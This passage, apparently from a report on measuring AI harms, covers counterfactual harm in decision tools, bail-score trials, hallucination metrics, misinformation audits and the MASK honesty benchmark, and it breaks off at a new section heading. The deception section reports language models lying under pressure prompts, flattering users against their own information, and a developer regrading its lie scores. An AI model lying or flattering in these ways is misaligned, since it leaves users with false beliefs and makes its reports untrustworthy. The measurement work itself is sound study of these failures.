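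Researchers can estimate the harm from some AI tools before anyone uses them, if they make a plausible assumption. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies tools that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers and require the expert to choose from it. The tool harms a decision if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist. The assumption is that shortening a list never misleads an expert as long as the right answer stays on it. Harm then occurs only when the expert would have been right alone and the tool leaves out the right answer. If an expert classifies 1,000 images alone and gets 800 right, and the tool would have left out the right answer for 30 of those 800, it would have harmed 3% of the 1,000 decisions.

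No experiment can verify this assumption, because it concerns the same expert facing the same image with two different lists. Experiments can test a weaker version, that shorter lists containing the right answer do not lower experts' average accuracy. This version allows the tool to mislead some experts if it helps at least as many others. In the example, suppose the right answer is on the list for 150 of the 200 images that the expert got wrong. The tool can help with at most those 150, so it can mislead the expert on at most another 150, and harm lies between 3% and 18%. Using data from two studies of human participants, Straitouri and colleagues found that greater accuracy came with more harm.

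### Should harm that nobody can observe guide decisions?

Statisticians working on personalised medicine disagree about whether these quantities should influence treatment at all. In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), Mueller and Pearl argue that data from outside a trial can reveal how individuals respond. One of their examples, which Dawid and Senn (2023) reanalyse in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, is a trial in which 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% without it, for men and women alike. The trial data alone are consistent with the drug harming anywhere from 0% to 21% of patients.

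Of the men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 49% took it and recovered, 21% took it and did not, 21% refused it and recovered, and 9% refused it and did not. The 21% who refused it and recovered account for every recovery that the trial found without the drug, so men who would choose the drug never recover without it. Likewise, the 49% who took it and recovered account for every recovery with the drug, so men who would refuse it never recover if they are given it. The drug therefore harms exactly 21% of men, those who would refuse it and recover. Women's choices and outcomes were different, and the same reasoning shows that the drug harms none of them.

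Dawid and Senn accept the arithmetic but call the approach "dangerously misguided". Nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient, and they doubt that the unobserved one really exists. They also think the assumptions are implausible, because patients in the trial and patients who chose for themselves would need to be alike, including in what they would choose. They cite an arthritis study made up of two trials with nearly identical designs, in which patients taking the same drug still had different outcomes.

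They object on ethical grounds that weighing harm more heavily than benefit can leave more people ill. Suppose doctors treat men only if the benefit is more than three times the harm. The benefit is 49% and the harm 21%, so they withhold the drug, and 21% of men recover instead of 49%. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, also argue that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under a policy that counts counterfactual harm than under one based on expected outcomes.

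Mueller and Pearl replied that only counterfactual analysis would detect the harmful treatment in an example of theirs. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) answers that Mueller and Pearl gave the additional data only to the counterfactual analysis. It proves that the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm when they use the same information. The drug example shows how ordinary statistics can use this information. If doctors ask each man what he would choose and follow his answer, 70% of men recover, more than if doctors treat all of them or none.

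If doctors can't learn what the men would choose, the disagreement is about values. Withholding the drug prevents the 21 bad outcomes per 100 men that it would cause, but allows the 49 that it would have prevented. Beckers and colleagues point out that Dawid and Senn's rule is the special case in which harm aversion is zero. The case for that rule is strong when the aim is to help as many people as possible, but the rule does not measure how many people a system made worse off, which is what someone assessing responsibility wants to know. That number is often best reported as a range, with the assumptions behind any narrower figure stated.

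### Selective labels

Some of the best field evidence on algorithm-assisted decisions comes from courts. In many parts of the United States, judges receive a score called the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial. It uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. This simple points system counts as AI only in a broad sense, but the methods for evaluating it apply equally to more complex systems.

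Knowing whether a judge detained people needlessly requires knowing what those people would have done if released, but outcomes are visible only for people who were released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, explain that filling the gap with data on released people who have similar records is risky, because the judge may have noticed something the records leave out, such as a gang tattoo. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 people with identical records, and 8 of the 80 commit a crime. Applying that 10% rate to the 20 detained people suggests that 18 were detained needlessly. If the judge had good reasons for singling them out, the true number might be 10.

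One solution is to study courts that assign cases to judges at random. Lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would detain, so researchers can observe how those people behave. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this method and simulated outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judges detained. Kleinberg's team estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. These estimates assume that judges always follow the algorithm's recommendations, so they do not show what happens when judges are free to ignore it.

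### Trials with real judges

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of such a score with real judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge the score only if the case number was even. The table shows early results for 1,891 people, counting only each person's first case. "Released" means the judge did not require cash bail, a deposit a person must pay to leave jail.

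| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Released, then committed a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Released, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| New crime, whether released or given cash bail | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |

The score made little difference overall to the judge's decisions or to what people did afterwards. There were hints that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

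Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the trial to get round selective labels. A judge can make two kinds of mistake, releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime or demanding cash bail from someone who would not have. The second kind is invisible, but it follows from a subtraction:

needless bail = share who would commit no crime if released − share released who commit none

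Random assignment makes the first term on the right the same, on average, with and without the score, so it cancels out when we compare the two groups and leaves only quantities we can observe. In the table, the share released without a new crime is 0.7 percentage points higher with the score, so needless bail is 0.7 points lower. Mistaken releases are 1.1 points lower. The total error rate therefore falls by about 1.7 points, but the margin of error on this simple comparison is around 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for details of the cases and also found no significant improvement.

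The cancellation works only if the score affects the arrested people solely through the judge's decision, so they were not told whether the judge had seen the score.

No group in the trial had its cases decided by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how such decisions would compare with the judge's. When the score recommends release, the outcome of releasing the person is known if the judge did so, but not if the judge demanded bail. The range was still narrow enough to show that decisions based on the score alone would require needless bail significantly more often than the judge's. For violent crime, their total error rate was also significantly higher.

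Which system is better depends on how bad each mistake is. If the concern is missed court dates, the judge alone is preferable to the score alone when needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. The score alone was not clearly preferable at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The researchers also tested decisions by Llama 3, an older language model, which, like the score, required needless bail more often than the judge did. Both comparisons use interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial.

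An average effect near zero does not show that the score harmed nobody. In the table, 72.0% of people committed no new crime when the judge decided alone, and 72.7% committed none when the judge had the score. From these figures, the formula for the range gives between 0% and 27.3% of people harmed, meaning that they would commit a new crime if the judge saw the score but not if the judge decided alone. The true figure is probably near 0%, since judges often ignore such advice, but the trial's averages can't establish that.

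### Who gains from bail?

The Dane County analysis counts a mistaken release the same whether or not bail would have prevented the crime. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies people by what they would do under each decision.

| Group | If released | If given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime |
| Backlash | No new crime | New crime |
| Preventable | New crime | No new crime |
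| Hopeless | New crime | New crime |

A conventional risk score treats the preventable and hopeless groups alike, because people in both would commit a crime if released. But bail prevents the crime only in the preventable group. In the backlash group, bail leads to the crime.

They applied this to a trial in four Utah counties with 9,855 first-arrest cases, in which judges decided from paper files. The score had more influence here than in Wisconsin. Judges released 18.3% of people when they did not see the score and 23.6% when they did. Judges were also much harsher than the score recommended. Without seeing it, they demanded cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases.

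Whether the score improved decisions depended on the values assigned to the outcomes. The greater the loss the researchers assigned to cash bail, the more often judges with the score did better than judges alone, as expected when the score makes judges more lenient. The comparison also changed with the weight given to regret over detaining someone who would have committed no crime. For some combinations of values, the data did not show that either was better.

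Nobody can tell which of the four groups a particular person belongs to, so Imai and colleagues restrict their scoring. They add one value for what happened and another for what would have happened under the other decision, and neither value may depend on the other. The total then requires only the average outcome under release and the average under bail. They can estimate both if the case files contain everything that influenced the judges, which is plausible in Utah because the researchers obtained the same files as the judges. Richens's measure of harm doesn't fit this restriction because it counts a crime after bail as harm only if the person would have committed none after release. The Utah method can therefore compare policies under many sets of values, but it can't show how many people committed a crime because of bail.

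## Measuring false statements and exposure to misinformation

The bail studies could take their outcomes from court records, but nobody keeps a record of the false statements that AI systems make, so researchers have to check statements against a source before they can count the false ones. The speaker's state of mind doesn't matter at this stage. An assistant that gives the wrong date for a battle has made a false statement even if it had the right date available.

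### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements. Claim-level scoring splits the answer into short claims that each state one fact, checks every claim against a source, and reports the share that the source supports. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes in physics" contains four claims: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won two Nobel Prizes, and both were in physics. The last claim is false because her second prize was for chemistry, so the sentence scores 75%.

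Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced a well-known version in *FActScore*, which scores biographies against Wikipedia. Human checkers found support for 58% of the claims in biographies by the ChatGPT of the time, and for 71% of those by Perplexity, which could search the web. These figures measure agreement with Wikipedia, so a true claim that the article omits lowers the score, and a false claim that matches a mistake in the article can raise it. Reporting "contradicted" and "not found" claims separately shows how much of a low score might come from gaps in the source.

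The share of claims that are supported, called precision, also doesn't account for length, so a model can score 100% by writing one safe sentence. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines precision with recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number of facts a reader is assumed to want. Recall is capped at 1.

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

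When K is 64, an answer with 10 claims, all supported, scores 0.27. An answer with 80 claims, 64 supported and 16 unsupported, scores 0.89. A reader who is bothered more by errors than by a short answer would prefer the first.

Lawyers may not accept any errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page describes a legal benchmark that gives no credit to a document containing a material hallucination, however good the rest is. If each claim in a 200-claim document has an independent 99% chance of being right, the document has a 13% chance of being free of errors. The same model could therefore score 99% by the share of claims supported and 13% by the share of error-free documents.

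Splitting an answer into claims also discards what the claims imply together. "Twelve people died in the week after their vaccination" may be true and still mislead, if twelve deaths would be expected in any week. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks related to deception and found that all of them test for made-up content, but only nine test for omissions and three touch on true statements that mislead. Omissions are hard to score because somebody has to specify what the answer should have included.

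### What to divide the errors by

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and either may decline to answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 20 |
| Declined | 8 | 40 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 13% | 33% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 33% |

Model A makes fewer false statements than model B, and any answer it gives is more likely to be true. But it looks almost twice as bad on the last measure, which many people call the "hallucination rate". That rate is how often a model guesses when it can't produce the right answer. Because it leaves out the questions the model got right, it doesn't measure how often users receive false answers.

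Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes this rate for its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. An AI grader labels each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The two main scores are:

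hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The next table shows results from autumn 2026 on version 1.1, which has a revised set of questions. Figures marked ~ are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
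| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | ~12 | ~57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ~65 | ~17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | ~4 | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | ~2 | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives about five fewer false answers per 100 questions. The two Gemini models do best on both measures, though they also answer fewer questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% and the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2. Its accuracy must then be between about 65% and 79%, so it gives between 12 and 21 false answers per 100 questions. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore make fewer false statements than Opus 5.5, despite its higher hallucination rate.

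The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. This means the model gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40 of every 100 questions asked. The article defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, which can't be right because the correct and incorrect answers would then add up to more than 100%.

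A model that declined every question would have a perfect hallucination rate of 0%. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The net score only partly solves this problem. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested in 2025.

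The net score also subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the older questions, gave Argon and GPT-6 Astra almost the same net score, 42 and 43. Argon got 50% right and about 8% wrong, while Astra got 63% right and about 19% wrong. If wrong answers counted twice as much, Argon would lead by about 35 to 25. If a wrong answer loses k times what a right one earns, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k is 1 and 90% when k is 9. A medical service might reasonably want the 90% threshold.

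Scores depend on the questions too. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% on the old set to 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). These rates don't estimate how often the models mislead people in ordinary use, where they can often search the web and most questions are easier.

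### Audits of news and known falsehoods

Auditors who want to know how chatbots handle current events have to choose questions and judge the answers themselves. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, did this with the BBC for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The audit used 30 core news questions, according to Radiodays Europe.

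Headlines reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. The EBU (2025) also found that 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. The 20% is much closer to a rate of false answers, though it includes outdated information. A measure that counts an answer as bad if it fails any of several criteria can only rise as auditors add criteria, and it combines different faults. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports that Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

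The journalists were well qualified to spot errors about their own countries, but they were also judging how assistants used their own industry's work. They did this in June and July 2025, so the results don't describe current models. Since the auditors chose the questions, the 20% figure doesn't measure the share of news answers that mislead actual users.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs a narrower test of whether chatbots repeat falsehoods already in circulation. Its August 2025 audit, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, tested ten chatbots on ten false claims, using three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one written as if by someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier.

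Much of that increase came from chatbots declining less often. They declined 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025, so the share they answered by debunking the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts they answered, the share of false replies rose from 26% to 35%, which is still a deterioration but far from a doubling. The sample is also small, because NewsGuard builds all the prompts from only ten claims, and a chatbot that writes a false article on request has not misled the person who asked for it.

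In 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This doesn't show that chatbots have improved since 2025, because the claims, prompts and selection of chatbots were different. Most audits lack a comparison with search engines, which is useful because many people who don't ask a chatbot would use a search engine.

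Most auditors ask each question once, which misses two kinds of variation. The fact-checking charity Full Fact began its benchmark with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report on answers that change from day to day. Answers can also change within a conversation. Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (2026) reports that chatbots gave way on climate facts when users pushed back. Auditors can capture the first kind by repeating questions on several days, and the second by scripting a few user objections.

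### Prevalence, exposure, belief and discernment

Audits measure prevalence, the share of outputs that are false. Exposure is the number of times people see a falsehood. It can be high even when prevalence is low, because one popular story may have more readers than a million obscure ones. Belief is the share of people who accept the falsehood. The Sofia Globe article cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 7% of online news readers used AI assistants to get news in 2025. The survey puts a rough limit on how many people chatbots could mislead about the news, but it can't show which answers respondents received or whether they believed them.

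Reducing belief in falsehoods is not enough, because people can achieve that by believing nothing. Researchers therefore measure discernment, usually as average belief in true items minus average belief in false ones. Suppose a campaign against misinformation has these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines believed | 90% | 65% |
| False headlines believed | 60% | 35% |
| Discernment (the gap) | 30 points | 30 points |
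| d′ (signal detection) | 1.03 | 0.77 |

Belief in false headlines has fallen by 25 points, which looks like a success, but discernment hasn't changed. The last row comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar operators trying to tell aircraft from noise. It separates the ability to tell true from false, d′, from a general readiness to believe, c:

d′ = z(share of true items believed) − z(share of false items believed)

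c = −½ × [z(share of true items believed) + z(share of false items believed)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the example, c rises from −0.77 to 0, so people have become more sceptical of all headlines, and d′ falls, so they have become worse at telling true headlines from false ones. This result depends on the assumption that people's impressions of how true the headlines are follow two bell curves with equal spread, one for true headlines and one for false, so careful studies also report the raw shares.

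In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on games that teach players to spot manipulation. They found that the games mainly made players more likely to call any news item false.

Experiments also tend to show people a much higher share of false items than they see in everyday life, often half. If 100 of every 10,000 headlines people see are false, the campaign in the table prevents 25 false beliefs and 2,475 true ones.

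An accurate AI fact-checker doesn't necessarily improve people's discernment. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people headlines along with fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but people who saw its fact-checks were on average no better at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when the model was unsure.

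### Exposure times effect

A falsehood can do damage only if people see it and it changes what they think or do. This suggests a simple estimate:

impact = exposure × effect per exposure

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (*Science*, 2024), Allen, Watts and Rand estimated how links about vaccines on Facebook affected people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They first ran experiments on 18,725 people to measure how much reading particular headlines changed this intention. Headlines suggesting that the vaccine was harmful to health lowered it most, whether or not they were true. The researchers then used crowdworkers' ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine links that were popular on Facebook in early 2021, and multiplied each prediction by the link's number of views.

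Stories that fact-checkers flagged as false had a larger effect per view than the rest, but they received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the total. Allen and colleagues estimate that the flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user, while vaccine-sceptical stories without a flag lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Many of the unflagged stories were accurate reports by mainstream outlets. Nearly 55 million people saw one *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, more than six times the views of all the flagged stories.

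That headline would have passed a claim-level check because the doctor did die, but it misled readers by suggesting a cause that nobody had established. Counting false claims would have missed most of the estimated effect.

The size of the effect is less certain than the ranking. The experiments recorded what people intended just after reading a headline, but intentions fade and don't always lead to action. The estimate also assumes that effects in an experiment carry over to a news feed. Multiplying average exposure by average effect can greatly overstate the impact if the people who see the most are the hardest to influence. Suppose half of a population sees a story ten times and ignores it, while the other half never sees it but would have moved by 2 points per view. The averages are 5 views and 1 point per view, which gives an estimated impact of 5 points, although the story influenced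 nobody.

Later work supports the concern about accurate stories. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news for promoting potentially misleading narratives* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) examined articles from reliable outlets on Twitter. Articles that users shared alongside unreliable sources were more likely than others from the same outlets to contain narratives common in misinformation.

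The accuracy of a chatbot's claims may also be linked to their effect on people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) checked 466,769 claims that 19 models made in political conversations with almost 77,000 people. The training methods and prompts that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An estimate that multiplies the average rate of false claims by their average effect would miss this link.

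Few studies have measured how generative AI harms the information people rely on. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers and reports on this possible harm. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, and all nine used one-off laboratory experiments or surveys.

### How much of the falsehood online comes from AI?

Counting AI-generated falsehoods requires labelling whether each item is false and whether AI produced it. Lai and colleagues describe three ways to identify AI-generated content. People can look for signs such as misaligned eyes in a photograph, but this gets harder as models improve. Software can classify the content, with varying reliability. Developers can attach watermarks or records of origin, but others can fake or remove these, and makers of open models may never add them.

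The marketing firm Graphite ran a software detector on 65,000 English-language web articles for *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025). The share of new articles that the detector labelled as mostly AI-written reached about half by late 2024. When Graphite tested the detector, it wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT existed and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had GPT-4o write. With these error rates, the standard correction for an imperfect grader lowers the estimate from 50% to 48%.

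The 0.6% miss rate may not apply to articles written by other models, or to text that a person has edited to sound more natural. If the detector caught only 60% of the AI articles online, the corrected share of AI articles would be 82%. Graphite can measure false alarms because it has old articles that AI can't have written, but nobody has an equally reliable sample of AI text that people have tried to disguise.

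False alarms matter more where AI text is less common. If the same detector flagged 5% of a set of political posts, the corrected share would be 0.8%. If its false-alarm rate on short, informal posts were 5% rather than 4.2%, the corrected share would be zero. A researcher would still have to find out which of the AI-written posts were false and how many people saw them. Exposure could again be much lower than prevalence, since Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles in Google's search results.

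## Measuring deception

A count of false statements doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from lies. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an assistant that tells a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The assistant might lack accurate information and make a plausible guess. It might have contrary information but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or the false claim might serve a goal the assistant has, such as keeping the user engaged. The user reads the same sentence in all three cases, and which of them count as deception depends on the definition.

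### What each definition requires a tester to show

Shi and colleagues, following a 2024 survey by Park and colleagues, define deception as producing outputs that systematically cause or maintain false beliefs in the people who receive them. A tester who uses this definition has to show that people came away with false beliefs and that this happened repeatedly, but doesn't have to show what went on inside the model.

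*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) measures lying, which it defines as making a statement that contradicts one's own belief, with the intent that the receiver will believe it. A statement can be a lie even if it fools nobody, but the tester has to establish what the model believes. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du et al., 2025) uses a definition adapted from psychology, in which deception is a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. This definition also covers concealment, and applying it requires evidence of the model's aim.

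| Why the assistant made the supplement claim | Systematic false beliefs? | Lie? | Deliberate attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It guessed | Yes, if such claims recur and users believe them | No | No |
| It agreed with the user against its own information | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Only if pleasing the user is an aim |
| It had a goal that the claim served | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes |

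The last two definitions assume that a model can believe and intend things, which many people doubt. Ren and colleagues respond by defining a model's belief as something a tester can observe. It is the answer the model gives when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided that it repeats the answer and answers related questions consistently. They found that larger models pass these consistency checks more often. Anthropic, which used scenarios from MASK to collect examples of models lying, makes a similar argument. It says that something has gone wrong if a model gives one answer to a neutral question, gives the opposite answer under pressure and insists on it when challenged, whether one calls this lying or inconsistency.

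This reply works better for belief than for intent. Ren and colleagues write scenarios in which a false answer could plausibly mislead somebody, and take the intent from the scenario rather than testing for it. Consistency checks also can't expose a deceptive model that gives the same false answer in every setting, because the answer looks like an honest mistake. For this reason, Wu and colleagues object to treating a model's answer to a neutral question as honest.

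### How MASK works

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it from 1,500 examples, publishing 1,000 and keeping the rest private. Each example starts with a proposition with a checkable answer, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%" (the rate was 11.4%).

The tester then sends the model a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to say something false. For the poverty example, an invented prompt might cast the model as press officer to a politician who boasts of having nearly ended poverty, and have a journalist ask whether the poverty rate was above 5%. In separate conversations, the tester asks neutral questions to find out what the model believes. The tester asks the direct question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, also asks two related questions.

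An AI grader classifies each answer's position on the proposition as "above 5%", "not above 5%" or "no clear position". A program then compares the position given under pressure with the one given in response to a neutral prompt. Ren and colleagues found this more reliable than asking a grader directly whether two answers conflict.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
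| Above 5% every time | Not above 5% | Lie |
| Above 5% every time | Above 5% | Honest |
| Above 5% every time | "Estimates vary" | Evasion |
| Different each time | Not above 5% | No belief, so not a lie |
| Not above 5% every time | Above 5% | Lie, although the statement is true |

The last row shows how the benchmark separates honesty from accuracy. It counts a model as accurate if its neutral answer matches the facts, and as honest if its answer under pressure matches its neutral answer.

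The pressure prompt must not contain new evidence. If the press officer's instructions cited a new study putting poverty at 4%, a changed answer could be an honest change of mind. In about 27% of the examples, the prompt supplies the relevant facts, such as a product's known defect, and encourages the model to tell the user something different. MASK includes no belief questions in these cases and assumes that the model believes the facts in the prompt.

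Ren and colleagues checked MASK's automated graders by labelling 150 examples by hand. The two sets of labels agreed 86.4% of the time, though some of that agreement would occur by chance. They also removed the pressure on GPT-4o and asked it whether it had just lied. Its answers matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or dishonest. Telling two older Llama models to be honest raised their scores, as it should if the benchmark measures honesty, though both models still lied.

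### Does honesty improve with scale?

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of the examples. Among 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

Part of that fall may come from the scoring. MASK never counts a model without a consistent belief as lying, and small models fail the consistency checks more often, so a small model can get a good honesty score because its beliefs are inconsistent. The safer conclusion is that making models larger did not by itself make them more honest.

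That pattern has since weakened. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports full runs on seven newer models. Most were as honest as the old trend predicted or less so, but two were much more honest and also among the most accurate. This suggests that a developer's training choices affect a model's honesty more than its size does.

The early scores are out of date. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, the honesty score is the share of examples in which a model did not lie. The highest score is 96.28%. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 95.33% when it reasoned before answering, and GPT-4o scored 60.07%. The honesty score also counts responses that are evasive or reveal no belief, which according to Scale Labs make up about 25% to 35% of a typical model's responses. If that range applied to the top model, it would have told the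 truth in only 61% to 71% of the examples.

Newer models also have an advantage. Scale Labs explains that people wrote the pressure prompts to work against seven models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. A new model may resist those tactics and still give in to others.

### Does role-play count as lying?

The AI company xAI uses MASK to define deception in its safety reports. Its published scores for its Grok models fall steeply between April 2026 and the next version of the test.

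| Model | Version of the test | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK, as modified by xAI | 43% |
| Grok 4.20 | MASK, as modified by xAI | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

The first two figures come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the third from its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and the last from its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The corrected test no longer counts a response as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role rather than stating a genuine belief.

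This changes a large part of what MASK measures, because many of its prompts pressure the model by giving it a role. A good argument for the change is that a user who asks for a villain's speech isn't deceived when the villain lies. But the invented press officer's false answer would mislead the journalist and their readers, even though the model is playing a part. A better rule would depend on whether the person receiving the statement knows it is role-play.

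These scores don't show how much of the drop from 27% to 0.67% reflects greater honesty. If Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 behaved identically but the new grader excused 39 of every 40 contradictions as role-play, the score would still fall from 27% to about 0.7%. Scoring one model under both grading rules would show how much of the drop came from the change in grading. The two rectified scores are more comparable with each other, and between them the rate nearly tripled from a very low level.

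The grading rule matters when a company ties decisions to the score. xAI once set itself a limit of 50% on MASK, which would be far easier to meet under the rectified rule. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post, points out that the company soon afterwards released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. For Grok 4.5, xAI treated the score as an indicator to track rather than a test the model had to pass.

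### The problem of evasive answers

As with hallucination rates, the choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each respond to 100 pressure prompts.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 30 | 40 |
| Honest answers | 20 | 60 |
| Evasions | 50 | 0 |
| Share of all responses that are not lies (MASK's honesty score) | 70% | 60% |
| Share of definite answers that are honest | 40% | 60% |

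Model X scores better on MASK because it tells fewer lies, but Model Y scores better if one excludes evasions, because a larger share of its definite answers are honest. X would be the better choice for limiting the number of lies that reach the public, while Y would be better for a user who has received a definite answer and wants to know whether to trust it.

MASK's choice has some merit, since a model that always declined to answer would tell no lies. Leaving out evasions also means comparing models on different prompts, and the prompts X evaded may have been the hardest. But the evasion category combines open refusals to comment, vague answers that leave a false impression, and cases where the model has no stable belief to contradict.

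Separating cases with no stable belief from other evasions can change the result again. If X had no stable belief in 20 of its 50 evasions, it lied in 30 of the 80 cases where it did, or 37.5%, which is close to Y's 40%. Publishing separate counts for lies, honest answers, refusals and missing beliefs would let readers calculate whichever rate they need.

### Raising the pressure

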